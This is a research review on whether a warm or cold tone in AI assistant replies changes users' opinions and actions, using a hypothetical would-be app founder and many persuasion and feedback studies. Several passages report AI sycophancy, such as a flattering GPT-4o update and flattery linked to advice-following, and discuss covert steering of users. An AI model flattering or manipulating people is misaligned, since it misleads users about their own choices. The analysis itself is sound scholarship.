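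The journal trials were much smaller, with a median of 484 people per nudge against about 10,000 for the government teams. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that a trial without a significant result had about a one-in-ten chance of publication. Correcting for this lowered the journal average to 3.2 points, with a standard error of 1.9. The later journal version of their *RCTs to scale* attributes about 70% of the gap to selective publication and most of the rest to differences between the nudges, such as academics more often nudging people in person.

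Even the 1.4 points may overstate the effect of wording. In 61% of the government trials, the comparison group received no message, so part of the effect could come from simply hearing from the government. However, the effect was about the same in the trials that used only email or added no extra communication.

When Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) corrected for publication bias in studies that tried to change behaviour without paying people, the average effect disappeared there too (*No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*).

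### What to expect from a warm reply

Suppose the app builder has a 50% chance of resigning after a cold "go ahead". The government trials increased the odds of acting by about a tenth, which would raise her chance to about 52%. The typical effect of a message design choice, a d of about 0.20, would raise it to about 58%. Based on framing and nudge research, we would therefore expect a warm tone to add between zero and eight percentage points on average. The effect in a particular case could be larger, or it could be negative.

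Anyone who expects an effect of 20 or 30 points because of the disease problem is assuming that warmth changes how the options look. If the assistant also describes the options more hopefully, a larger effect becomes plausible, though the food studies suggest that people's intentions may hardly change.

The effects of conversations with an assistant might exceed this range, partly because the app builder asked for advice while making up her mind, whereas most letters about unpaid bills arrive uninvited. *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that a nudge's effect depends on whether it pushes people towards something they already wanted. A user who describes her app idea to an assistant at length probably wants to build it, so a friendly "go ahead" may influence her more than a reminder about a fine influences its recipient.

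An assistant can also respond to what she writes, which a letter can't do, but the evidence that this makes it more persuasive is mixed. Argyle (2025) tested four kinds of AI-written political persuasion, some of which tailored the message to the reader or let people discuss it with the AI. All four changed attitudes, but tailoring and discussion were not much more effective than a single generic message. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI persuaded people mainly through the number of facts it supplied, which is a matter of substance rather than tone.

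Small effects could also become large through repetition. If every hopeful reply made her two percentage points more likely to resign and the effects added up, ten replies would take her from 50% to 70%. None of the research on framing or nudges shows that they would add up like this. She might stop noticing the cheerfulness after the second reply.

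## Whether a cold or critical reply stops people from building what they planned

Researchers have hardly tested truly cold assistants, so we know little about whether a cold reply would keep the app builder in her job. It might, if a friendly reply makes her slightly more likely to resign. Some people would welcome that effect, since an assistant that responds enthusiastically to every idea may encourage many bad ones.

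There is far more research on how people respond to criticism of their work, and harsh criticism is the closest thing to a cold reply that psychologists have studied at length. The comparison is imperfect because criticism is a matter of substance rather than tone, and the two "do not" replies in the table are equally critical.

### How people respond to criticism

Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, pooled 607 effects based on 23,663 observations. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but more than a third of the interventions made it worse. Kluger and DeNisi found no evidence that telling people about their failures had a different average effect from telling them about their successes.

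One theory suggests that feedback works best when it directs attention to the task, and less well the more it directs attention to the person. "You're so talented" and "you have no talent" would then have the same fault, because both direct the app builder's attention to herself rather than to practical matters such as her savings.

Criticism can even motivate people if they believe it. *Effects of feedback sign and credibility on goal setting and task performance* reports an experiment in which people who received negative feedback performed better than those who received positive feedback. The more credible the negative feedback, the higher the goals people set and the better they performed.

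A harsh critic may also seem more credible. In a 1983 study by Teresa Amabile, students judged the writers of unfavourable book reviews to be more intelligent but less likeable than the writers of favourable ones. If people judge assistants the same way, a cold objection could carry more weight than a friendly one. But Amabile's reviewers differed in their verdicts, so her result suggests that finding fault makes a critic seem intelligent. It doesn't show that an unfriendly manner has the same effect.

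Insulting criticism, however, can discourage people. In *Negative effects of destructive criticism* (1988), Robert Baron gave 83 students either constructive or destructive criticism of their work. The constructive version was specific and considerate and did not blame the person for poor work. The destructive version did the opposite, for instance by hinting at a lack of talent. It left students angrier, tenser and more inclined to resist the critic in future disagreements. In a second experiment with 106 students, those who received destructive criticism of one task set lower goals on two further tasks than those who received constructive criticism or no feedback. They also felt less capable.

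This is some evidence that harshness can deter people, but it does so indiscriminately. Baron's students lowered their goals on tasks the critic had not mentioned. An app builder treated similarly might give up a good plan as readily as a bad one.

We cannot attribute the effect to tone alone either, because the destructive criticism was also vaguer and blamed the person. Workplace research has the same problem. *When Feedback Crosses the Line* (Zhao, Dunkailo and colleagues, 2026) links destructive criticism to worse performance and higher staff turnover in research with 402 American employees. Its description of such criticism includes character attacks and public shaming, but also judgement without guidance, which is a fault of substance rather than tone.

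### Criticism with a reason attached

In *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust*, Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues (2014) measured whether 44 seventh-grade pupils would keep working on an essay after their teachers criticised it. The pupils had written about a personal hero, and their teachers, all of them White, wrote criticisms and suggestions on the drafts as usual. The researchers then attached one of two notes in the teacher's handwriting, chosen at random. Some pupils read that the comments were there to give them feedback. Others read that their teacher had very high expectations and knew they could meet them. Pupils had about a week to hand in a revised essay, but revising was optional.

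| | Plain note | High-expectations note |
|---|---|---|
| **African American pupils who revised** | 27% | 64% |
| **White pupils who revised** | 64% | 82% |

Each of these percentages comes from a group of 11 pupils, so the largest difference is between three pupils and seven. Overall, 73% revised after the high-expectations note and 45% after the plain one. By a simple calculation, the confidence interval for that difference runs from roughly zero to 55 percentage points. In the researchers' own model, which adjusts for the quality of the first draft and other differences, the effect was significant overall (p = .017) and among African American pupils, but not among White pupils. In a second experiment, similar notes improved the quality of the final drafts.

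The successful note contained two claims, one about the teacher's standards and one about the pupil's ability, so its success can't be credited to warmth alone. Yeager and colleagues review earlier laboratory studies that separated these claims from ordinary friendliness. When a White critic put praise before the criticism but mentioned neither standards nor ability, African American students responded no better than they did to criticism alone. Mentioning only high standards or only the students' ability to meet them didn't help either. Yeager and colleagues argue that students needed a reason to believe that the criticism didn't come from prejudice, and that praise alone didn't give them one.

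An AI assistant could not easily copy this. The researchers left out pupils with D and F grades because the note would have seemed insincere to them, and it carried more weight because it came from a teacher who knew the pupil. An assistant knows the app builder only from a few messages and could send the same sentence to anyone. The researchers also counted persistence as a success, which makes sense for a school essay, but if the app builder's plan is bad, telling her she can surely make it work is sycophancy.

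### Why an order can backfire

*Reactance*, which the psychologist Jack Brehm described in 1966, is the urge to resist when somebody seems to be taking away your freedom to choose. People who feel it may argue against the advice, get angry with the adviser, or do the forbidden thing to show that they still can. Controlling language, such as "you must" or "you should not", tends to provoke it. Stephen Rains's 2013 meta-analysis of 20 studies supported the view that reactance combines anger and counter-argument, which makes people less receptive to the message.

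A cold "do not" might therefore make the app builder more determined to resign. It is easy to use controlling language without meaning to, as the replies in the table show. The cold one opens with an order, "Keep the job", while the warm one begins "My advice is to keep the job". If the cold reply annoyed her, the order might be as much the cause as the missing greeting.

Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, compared direct and polite chatbots in a study of 158 people. Participants imagined that they had resolved to do something sensible, such as saving money, but were about to do the opposite. They told a chatbot their plan, and it tried to talk them out of it. For example, the direct chatbot told them not to buy a larger television and to save their money instead, while the polite one asked them to consider an alternative.

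On seven-point scales, the direct chatbot scored higher than the polite one for anger (2.45 against 1.73) and for threatening people's freedom (2.75 against 2.00). It scored lower for persuasiveness (2.62 against 3.44). The researchers also asked people how the reply had affected their intention. After the polite chatbot, 33% of answers described a change of plan, compared with 11% after the direct one. One person who got the direct version objected, "I don't want a technological parent", and some wanted to defy it even though they thought it was right.

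The gap is 22 percentage points, far more than we would expect from tone based on framing research. The researchers' test treated each person's two answers as independent. Even if we count each pair as a single answer, the interval is about 7 to 37 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

The content of the replies is a more likely explanation. The direct chatbot stated only what to do and what not to do. The polite one often added a reason, such as a smaller carbon footprint, or a more appealing alternative, such as a veggie wrap. A third chatbot expressed disapproval as if by accident, then corrected itself, with plenty of "um" and "hmm", before suggesting something better. People found it as threatening and irritating as the direct chatbot but significantly more persuasive, and 22% of their answers described a change of plan. Reactance can't explain why it was more persuasive,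 but its concrete suggestions might.

The outcome is also a weak guide to behaviour, because participants only had to agree to give up an imaginary television. They had also read in the scenarios that they had already decided to do the sensible thing, so the chatbot was reminding them of their own goal. The app builder may not have made any such decision. All the anger and threat scores were well below the midpoint of 4, so the typical participant didn't feel bullied even by the direct chatbot.

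Two earlier experiments that Cox and colleagues cite suggest that politeness does not always work best. In one, people complied more with a direct request that ended by reminding them that they were free to refuse than with a polite request. An assistant might therefore avoid reactance by adding "it's your decision" to a cold reply, without being any friendlier. In the other, a robot encouraged people to exercise. Participants found the polite version friendly but sometimes disingenuous, while the impolite version made them feel more competitive and exercise harder. This is one of the few tests of a rude machine that measured what people did. If the app builder took a cold "do not" as a challenge, it would make them more likely to build the app.

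### AI feedback on letters, lessons and code

Researchers have also studied how people revise real work after AI feedback, and there tone seems to affect feelings more than revisions.

Yang, Uhde and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary*, asked 137 people to write a cover letter for a job. Some days later, everyone received a harsh GPT-4 critique of their letter. About half of the critiques ended with a short summary that made the same points in an encouraging way. The researchers also gave each person a randomly assigned score for their letter, 2 or 4 out of 5.

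People who got the encouraging summary rated the feedback as fairer (6.17 versus 5.45 on a seven-point scale). They also rated their own effort and the quality of their revision more highly. But they didn't change their letters detectably more, and two independent raters found no significant difference in quality. The low score led people to rewrite more, which fits the older finding that negative feedback can increase effort. However, the experiment required everyone to lengthen the letter by at least 30 words, so it couldn't show whether a harsh critique makes people abandon their work, though one participant reported changing little after feeling attacked.

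*AI, Expert or Peer?* (Jacobsen, Mertens and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion. The study gave each of 273 trainee teachers one of 30 comments on a badly written goal for a mathematics lesson. Experts, fellow students and ChatGPT had written ten comments each, and the trainees had to guess which of these sources theirs came from. They rated ChatGPT's comments as fairer and more useful when they believed a human had written them. However, the quality of the comment predicted how many of its suggestions they carried out, while neither its real author nor its supposed one did.

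Jacobsen and colleagues then looked at tone separately from instructional content, such as explanations and suggestions. Comments with a more positive tone got better ratings for fairness and usefulness, but trainees didn't act on them more. Comments with better instructional content got better ratings and led to more changes. The researchers did not vary tone and content independently, and the main analysis of what trainees carried out included only 160 people. The instructions also told trainees to carry out the suggestions rather than their own ideas, which would reduce any effect of tone on their willingness to listen.

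Encouragement can reduce learning if it displaces information. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback*, had 199 college students practise a topic with an AI tutor. One version gave the correct answer and an explanation straight away. The other began with encouragement and hints, and revealed the answer only if the student was still struggling. Students found the second version more encouraging (4.39 against 3.95 out of 5) but scored lower on the final test (10.40 against 11.24 out of 20).

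The friendly tone probably wasn't the cause. Students who felt more encouraged tended to score higher, while those who submitted three or more answers to many tasks tended to score lower, perhaps because they were guessing. The sequenced version led to more of these repeated attempts, partly because students had to try again before they saw the answer. These results don't isolate the effect of tone, because the encouraging first reply also withheld the answer. For the app builder, the equivalent would be an assistant that praises her initiative and asks what she thinks the risks are, but doesn't mention that neither restaurant has offered to pay.

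Programmers are the closest match for this question because they build things and regularly get criticism of them. Alami, Cassee and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement in Code Review*, interviewed 20 software engineers about reviews of their own code by colleagues and by ChatGPT. Colleagues' criticism provoked stronger emotions than ChatGPT's, and the engineers described coping by viewing it more positively, talking it over, avoiding it or becoming defensive. ChatGPT's reviews took more effort to read because they were long and sometimes missed the context. Engineers said they might be more inclined to adopt AI feedback that was clear, concise, practical and neutral in tone, a style that resembles what many chatbot studies call cold. These are the engineers' own accounts, and the interviews can't show whether a different tone would have changed their code.

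One trial did measure persistence. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Zhou and colleagues with 257 beginner programmers, half of whom got AI explanations of their error messages. While that half had the explanations, they were less likely to take breaks or to keep trying without making progress. Nearly all the benefits disappeared when the researchers switched the explanations off. But the trial only compared help with no help, and didn't test whether the helper's warmth or coldness mattered.

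None of these experiments followed founders, programmers or researchers with a project of their own to see whether a cold reply made them drop it. A teacher or an experimenter set the tasks, and most participants had to finish them. Of these studies, the school essays come closest to a decision to continue or stop, but the pupils were 12 and 13 years old.

### Three ways to discourage a bad plan

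Suppose the app builder's plan is bad because her savings will run out before any restaurant pays. She tells the assistant she is about to resign and asks for help writing the letter.

The assistant could respond coldly, with only a correct but curt draft of the letter. She would learn nothing about her savings from this, and she can't know whether the curtness reflects a judgement of her plan, the assistant's usual manner or a changed setting. She may even take it as quiet approval, since Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies that way. If the coldness does put her off, it does so by making her feel worse, and it would have put her off a good plan too.

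Or the assistant could state the objection: "Eight months of savings runs out quickly, and neither restaurant has offered to pay." Unlike coldness, an objection can improve a plan as well as stop it, because she can check it and act on it. She might ask the restaurants for a deposit, or keep the job for another six months. She might also have a good answer, such as a partner's salary she hadn't mentioned.

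Suppose 50 people have good plans and 50 have bad ones. If an assistant's curt tone puts off one in ten people regardless of their plan, it stops five good plans and five bad ones. If the assistant instead raises a serious objection only to the bad plans, and one in ten of those people heed it, the objection stops five bad plans and no good ones. A real assistant would sometimes object to a good plan by mistake, but the person could at least answer the objection.

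The last possibility is to state the same objection warmly, perhaps by thanking her for explaining her idea and saying that the choice is hers. This conveys everything the plain objection does, and may make her less likely to feel ordered about, get angry and stop reading. The evidence that it would change her decision is weak, because Cox's polite chatbot gave better reasons as well as softer ones, and Yang's encouraging summaries made criticism seem fairer without changing the revisions. The assistant might also soften the objection so much that she no longer notices it. Some of Cox's participants complained that the polite chatbot wasn't firm enough. Adding a kind sentence before or after "neither restaurant has offered to pay" does no harm, but replacing it with "you may want to think about revenue at some point" makes a different and weaker claim.

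### What the developers' own rules say

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should behave, and both ask for something close to stating objections with care. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* tell the assistant not to flatter users or always agree with them. When users want criticism of their ideas, it should act as a "firm sounding board" instead of handing out praise. Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks the model to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". Claude may choose what to emphasise and say it with compassion, but it shouldn't give vague answers to avoid controversy or placate people.

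Both documents also restrict covert influence. The *Model Spec* tells the assistant not to steer users towards an agenda of its own by manipulating them psychologically or leaving out relevant facts. Anthropic's constitution limits Claude to legitimate means of persuasion, such as evidence and sound arguments, and allows appeals to emotion only if they are accurate and relevant. It treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. It would be hard to reconcile either document with an assistant that turned cold to discourage the app builder without telling her what was wrong with her plan, or one that used charm to get her to resign.

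These statements describe what the companies want, and their models don't always behave that way, as OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update showed. The statements also don't rule out a cold manner. Anthropic's constitution lets users ask for harsh feedback without diplomatic softening, so an app builder who finds the greetings tiresome can ask the assistant to state its objections bluntly.

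## Whether changed opinions become changed actions

A friendly reply may make the app builder more hopeful about her plan without leading her to resign. Her good mood may fade before she hands in her notice, or her partner may object. She may also have been too far from resigning for a change of mind to matter. Somebody who goes from 20% to 35% sure that she should leave will probably still stay. Because resigning is a yes-or-no decision, a small shift in opinion changes what people do only if they were already close to doing it.

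A larger change in people's opinions does not always lead to a larger change in what they decide. In the flood-barrier experiment, the four assistants lowered people's confidence in the experts by different amounts, yet about the same share of each group dropped the budget. A better mood after a conversation may not lead to better health over time either. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, relationship-seeking models left people about 2.5 points out of 100 happier after a conversation than relationship-avoiding ones did, but had no discernible effect on their emotional or social health over the month.

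### How much behaviour follows from an intention

In *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, Webb and Sheeran (2006) analysed 47 experiments in which a randomly assigned treatment had strengthened people's intentions, to estimate how much of that change carried over into behaviour. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour changed by 0.36, a little over half as much.

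Framing research suggested that a typical choice about the form of a message has an effect of about 0.20 standard deviations, enough to raise the app builder's chance of resigning from 50% to 58%. If that is the effect on her intention, and the same ratio holds, the effect on her behaviour is about 0.11 and her chance rises only to 54%. Even that may be too high, because a treatment that strengthens an intention can also change behaviour in ways that a greeting doesn't, such as by teaching people how to carry the intention out.

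How much people's behaviour changes also depends on what changed in their minds. *The impact of changing attitudes, norms, and self-efficacy on health-related intentions* (2015) pooled experiments on health. Changing people's attitudes moved their intentions by 0.50 standard deviations and their behaviour by 0.37. Changing their sense of what others do or expect moved intentions by 0.41 but behaviour by only 0.20. Changing *self-efficacy*, the belief that one is able to do something, moved intentions by 0.50 and behaviour by 0.46, so nearly all of the effect carried over. "You can do this" might therefore be the most consequential sentence in an encouraging reply. But it is a claim about the app builder's ability, so it is part of the reply's substance rather than its tone.

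### Eight chatbots and a virtual €10

*The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot's personality affects how much people give to charity. The 360 participants, all from the EU or the UK, had given to charity before. Each spent three minutes talking to a version of GPT-4o called Alex, which was raising money for animals displaced by growing cities. Alex had one of eight personalities, each a combination of optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Participants then received €10 and chose how much to donate.

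The €10 was virtual, so giving it away cost participants nothing, and the researchers had invented the charity. Genç and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that differences between groups carry over from virtual to real money, even if the amounts don't.

Donations did not differ significantly between the eight personalities (p = .07). Tested separately, authority and reasoning style had no detectable effect, but people tended to donate more when the assistant was pessimistic. That result just misses the usual threshold for significance (χ²(1) = 3.73, p = .05, or .053 before rounding). Pessimism accounted for about 1% of the variation in donations, or roughly 0.2 standard deviations, with an interval from about zero to 0.4. With three traits tested, the chance of at least one result below .05 is about one in seven even if none of them matters. The researchers had predicted that optimism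 would raise more money.

The effects on feelings were much clearer. People who met a pessimistic Alex rated it 0.22 points lower on trust (p = .02) and 0.37 points lower on competence (p < .001), and rated their own mood 1.85 points lower (p < .0001).

Donations were €0.97 higher for each extra point of trust in Alex and €0.92 higher for each extra point of perceived competence. If trust and perceived competence had caused the giving, the pessimistic versions should have raised about 55 cents less per person, but if anything they raised more. The most likely explanation is that people who feel like giving also think well of the fundraiser. Researchers who measure trust in an assistant therefore shouldn't assume that decisions will follow.

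Genç and colleagues suggest that people may have donated to relieve the bad mood Alex had put them in. They didn't test this, and they note that psychologists dispute the theory behind it. A simpler explanation is that the pessimistic versions gave people different reasons to donate. Those versions were instructed to focus on loss and death and never mention hope, while the optimistic versions were instructed to focus on success stories. Hearing that an animal is dying gives people a reason to donate, whatever the tone of the message. The experiment therefore compared emphasis frames rather than warm and cold tones.

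Some of Alex's personality traits were also hard to recognize. In a separate check with 193 people, 89% correctly identified whether Alex was optimistic or pessimistic, but only 59% identified whether it was authoritative or submissive. When Alex was both optimistic and submissive, fewer than a quarter noticed the submissiveness. Finding no effect of authority is therefore weak evidence that authority doesn't matter.

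### Petitions that people really signed

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether talking to an AI model could lead people to sign real petitions. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, the model either argued for a petition, on a topic such as facial recognition or child poverty, or chatted about something neutral. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

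The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. The best strategy for getting signatures, at 23.7 points, let the model combine all the others.

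These correlations are of limited value. With so few conditions, the 95% intervals run from about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first experiment and from −0.6 to 0.8 in the second. All eight strategies also raised signing by fairly similar amounts, which leaves little variation for opinions to predict. The results give a good reason not to assume that whatever persuades best will also get people to act, but they don't show that opinions and actions are unrelated.

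Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who had. The supporters already agreed and needed a push to sign. The app builder may be in the same position if she has wanted to build her app for a year and just hasn't quit her job.

This finding somewhat weakens the case for substance, because the largest experiments supporting it measured opinions. Facts still got many people to sign the petition, but they were no longer more effective than other approaches. The result doesn't show that friendliness would work better, since none of the eight strategies was simply a friendlier manner. One used vivid images of injustice and another helped people plan when and how they would act, both of which change what the assistant says. Signing a petition also takes a minute and costs nothing, unlike giving up a salary.

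### Advice that people say they followed

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, studied a situation closer to the app builder's. They had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a personal problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice.

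Nobody checked whether participants had followed the advice as they said. They may have misremembered what they did, or said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. In the control group, where the chatbot gave advice about hobbies, 59.5% also said they had followed it. The 16-point difference between the groups doesn't measure how much the advice changed people's behaviour, because the two groups received different advice. The study also had no group of people who had a problem to solve but received no advice, so we can't tell how many would have done the same thing anyway.

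People did not seem more cautious when more was at stake. More than 60% said they had followed advice that an AI grader classed as high-stakes. People who discussed their careers were less likely to follow the advice than people who discussed their health, but a clear majority of them still did.

The advice didn't make people happier than a chat about hobbies did. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had chatted about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice reported a larger improvement in well-being, but so did people who followed advice about their hobbies.

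Luettgau and colleagues varied how strongly the instructions stressed safety, whether the advice was specific or general, and whether the model knew personal details about the user, but they did not vary tone. Only the personal details made a reliable difference, raising the share who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. An AI grader also scored the conversations for sycophancy, but the overall score did not predict whether people followed the advice. When the researchers broke the score down afterwards, they found that people followed the advice more often when there was more flattery, but eager users may both draw out flattery and be readier to act.

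In the newest longitudinal study, a five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, participants reported after each conversation how ready they were to follow the model's advice. Their readiness rose by 0.08 points per session, or about 0.3 points from the first day to the fifth, whether or not the model knew anything about them. The topic changed every day, so the later topics may explain some of the rise.

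Unlike in Luettgau's trial, personalisation at first made people less ready to take advice. On the first day, readiness was 0.34 points lower with the model that remembered earlier conversations, and 0.39 points lower with the model that had read a survey about the user, than with the ordinary model. The model with memory had no earlier conversations to remember that day, so it differed from the ordinary one only in its instructions. Something about how it talked, or what it talked about, therefore made its advice less welcome. This is the closest the trial comes to showing an effect of tone, and the difference was about as large as the whole five-day rise.

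Akbulut and colleagues also measured behaviour in one task on the last day. Participants had to submit unusual uses for a household object and believed that part of their bonus depended on the uses being plausible. They did not accept more of the impossible suggestions from the personalised models than from the ordinary model. The researchers ran the task only once, so it can't show whether five days of advice had made people less critical.

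### How long the effects last

A changed opinion can affect what people do only if it lasts until they have a chance to act on it. In the 2025 political experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again a month after their conversations with GPT-4o and found that 36% to 42% of the original effect on their opinions remained. In their later experiments with debaters, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after 5 to 10 months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. People who had talked to the AI fundraiser were not detectably more generous when they got another chance to donate about four and a half months later.

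At these rates, a conversation that moved the app builder's opinion by 10 points would leave a shift of about four points after a month and between one and two after most of a year. These rates come from conversations full of arguments. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that opinions based on quick cues fade sooner than opinions people have thought through, so the effect of friendliness alone should fade even faster. But a brief effect can still matter if she does something hard to undo before it fades, such as resigning the same evening.

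Some effects on behavior last. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports an experiment that gave some patients access to a chatbot around a medical visit, through a link that expired straight afterwards. Three to six months later, these patients were no more or less likely than others to see a doctor, but there was still an effect on the medical tests they received. This may be because they kept consulting other AI tools, or because one conversation changed what they asked their doctors for. The experiment compared having a chatbot with not having one, so it provides no evidence about tone.

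### Which outcomes tone has moved

The table ranks the outcomes researchers measure, from the weakest evidence of a changed action to the strongest. An outcome is stronger evidence if it concerns something people did, if the researchers observed it themselves, and if it required people to give something up.

| Outcome | Example | Has tone moved it? |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings | Mood, or trust in the assistant | Yes, in several experiments |
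| Opinion | Confidence in the flood-barrier experts | Unclear: warmth reduced persuasion in one version of one experiment |
| Stated intention | Willingness to apologise | Not detectably when the content stayed the same |
| Choice with little or nothing at stake | A quiz answer, an imaginary budget | Once: people accepted more wrong answers from a warm chatbot (p = .030) |
| Reported action | Following advice, by one's own account | No random test of tone alone |
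| Observed action at a small cost | Revising a letter, exercising, signing a petition | Mixed: encouragement didn't detectably change letters, but people exercised harder for an impolite robot |
| Observed action with lasting consequences | Resigning from a job | No test of tone alone |

The order of the middle rows is debatable. Researchers see quiz answers directly, while a reported action may never have happened. But somebody who says she called her estranged brother is describing an event in her life, and most people have no reason to invent one.

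The effect on feelings is the only one that studies have found repeatedly. The French diabetes trial comes closest to testing a decision with lasting consequences, whether to take medicine, but it didn't test warmth alone.

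## Which users are most easily moved

Tone seems to have a small average effect on decisions, if any, but it could still have a large effect on a few people. Suppose 500 of 1,000 app builders would resign after a cold "go ahead" and 520 after a warm one, a rise of two percentage points. Warmth may have made everyone slightly more likely to resign, or it may have raised the chance from 50% to 70% for 100 people, which adds 20 resignations, and had no effect on the other 900. If another 100 found the warmth irritating and became 20 points less likely to resign, the average effect would be zero even though warmth had affected 200 people.

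We can't identify those 100 people by watching who resigns, because each person reads only one version of the reply and decides once. Researchers instead look for a trait that susceptible people tend to share, such as loneliness, by testing whether tone has a larger effect on people with that trait. Statisticians call this an *interaction* test. If the effect is larger, the trait is a *moderator* of tone's effect.

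Such a test can require many participants. If loneliness identified the susceptible 10% perfectly, an experiment with about 2,200 participants would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Real traits identify susceptible people less accurately. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 app builders are lonely, and only half of the susceptible people are among them. Warmth then adds 5 points for the lonely and 1.25 points for everyone else, and the experiment would need roughly 35,000 participants for the same 80% chance.

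A trait can also predict how much people rely on an assistant without changing how much its tone affects them. In a hypothetical case, trusting people follow 60% of a cold assistant's advice and 65% of a warm one's, while sceptical people follow 30% and 35%. Trusting people rely on the assistant much more, but warmth adds five percentage points for both groups. Most published findings about traits concern reliance in general.

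### Six tones and three roles for the AI

Okoso, Yang and Baba (2025), in *Do Expressions Change Decisions?*, looked for both an average effect of tone and differences between users. In three experiments, 845 participants each did the same tasks three times, first without help, then with an AI explanation in a neutral tone, and finally with the explanation in a randomly assigned tone. The assigned tone was neutral, formal, authoritative, humorous or a fifth option, which was romantic for films and casual for the other tasks. The researchers measured how much people's answers changed between the second and third rounds.

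| Role of the AI | Task | People | Effect of tone on answers | Effect of tone on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Rate how much you want to see invented films | 292 | Not significant (p = .18) | Not measured |
| Second opinion | Rate your agreement on public issues | 338 | Significant (p = .002) | Significant (p = .046) |
| Expert | Predict whether defendants will reoffend | 215 | Not significant (p = .95) | Significant (p = .042) |

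Only humour clearly changed opinions. People who read the joking version shifted away from the AI's position, compared with those who read the formal, authoritative or neutral version. The casual tone, meant to be relaxed and friendly, was the closest of the six to warmth. Its effect on agreement did not differ significantly from any other tone's. Based on the published figures, tone accounted for about 5% of the variation in how much people's agreement changed.

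The jokes also changed the argument. The neutral version said that cancelling student debt can reduce financial stress, while the humorous one compared doing so to a "financial spa day". Someone who was less convinced by the joke may have been responding to a weaker case. The authoritative version made a stronger claim than the neutral one, saying that cancelling debt "will decisively reduce" stress.

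Everybody read the neutral version first, and the group that read it again is a fair control for the effect of repetition. But people who have already answered a question twice may stick to their answer, which would make the effect of tone look smaller. They could also notice the change in wording and guess what the researchers were testing, which might make the effect look larger.

Okoso and colleagues report in their abstract that tone influenced older users more. Their evidence is two correlations from the film task. The older people were, the more their interest tended to rise after a formal advertisement (r = 0.31) and fall after a romantic one (r = −0.31). This looks more like a difference in taste than greater sensitivity to tone in general. The same correlations could appear if young people changed their ratings and older people didn't. The researchers tested age and five personality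 traits against every tone and outcome, about 180 correlations in all, and only these two were significant. Age did not significantly change the effect of tone on opinions or on predictions about defendants.

None of the personality results was significant. The mismatch the abstract mentions between extroverts' perceptions and their decisions comes from comparing two studies. In earlier research, extroversion affected how persuasive and trustworthy people found recommendations in different tones, but in this study it had no detectable effect on their choices.

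Gender interacted with tone in two of the experiments. Men tended to raise their ratings after a romantic film advertisement and women to lower theirs (p = .047 for the interaction). Women tended to change their predictions about defendants more than men did after an authoritative explanation (p = .013). However, follow-up comparisons between men and women within each tone were not significant.

Some comments suggest that the same tone can move people in opposite directions, which an average would hide. One participant gave films higher scores because the romantic language was "richer and more expressive", while another found it overdone and lost interest. The defendant task partly checks for this because the researchers measured the size of each change regardless of its direction. If a tone pushed some people's predictions up and others' down, those who read it should have changed their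 predictions more than those who reread the neutral version. The researchers detected no such difference, but with groups of 35 to 59 people they could easily have missed a susceptible minority.

### Who relies on an assistant anyway

In the factual-question experiment by Yazan and colleagues, trust in chatbots predicted agreement with wrong answers about as strongly as warmth did. People whose trust was one standard deviation higher had twice the odds of agreeing. But people reported their trust after the quiz, so accepting the answers may have raised it.

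The best predictor of whether people agreed with the chatbot was how hard they thought the question was for it. A one-standard-deviation increase in perceived difficulty cut the odds of agreeing by about 85% when the chatbot was wrong and by almost 80% when it was right, so doubt made people less likely to accept good answers as well as bad ones.

Whether people checked answers depended mostly on the person and very little on the question. People who trusted chatbots opened fewer ordinary websites, but opening more of them did not predict better accuracy. The researchers chose questions on which online sources conflict, so a search could easily lead to the same mistake. People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate.

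People who said they knew a topic were more likely to accept a chatbot's wrong answer about it, with odds about 1.5 times as high for each standard deviation increase in reported familiarity. This may be peculiar to trick questions. For the question of which single man-eating animal had killed the most people, the chatbot's wrong answer was a mosquito. Someone who half remembers that mosquitoes are the deadliest animals would find that convincing. A real expert would probably notice that it doesn't fit the question, but the experiment didn't measure expertise.

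The findings on AI literacy seem to conflict. In both of their experiments, Yazan and colleagues asked people to rate their familiarity with seven AI-related terms. In the quiz, people with higher ratings were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. In the flood-barrier experiment, people with higher ratings were more likely to reject the experts' budget after the assistant argued against it, even though they trusted the assistant's competence less.

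These results may be compatible. Literacy did not detectably reduce agreement with the chatbot's wrong answers in the quiz, so more literate people may just have been better at finding the right answer once they had rejected the wrong one. The flood-barrier question had no right answer, so following the assistant there wasn't necessarily a mistake. The ratings may also partly measure confidence, as the researchers suggest.

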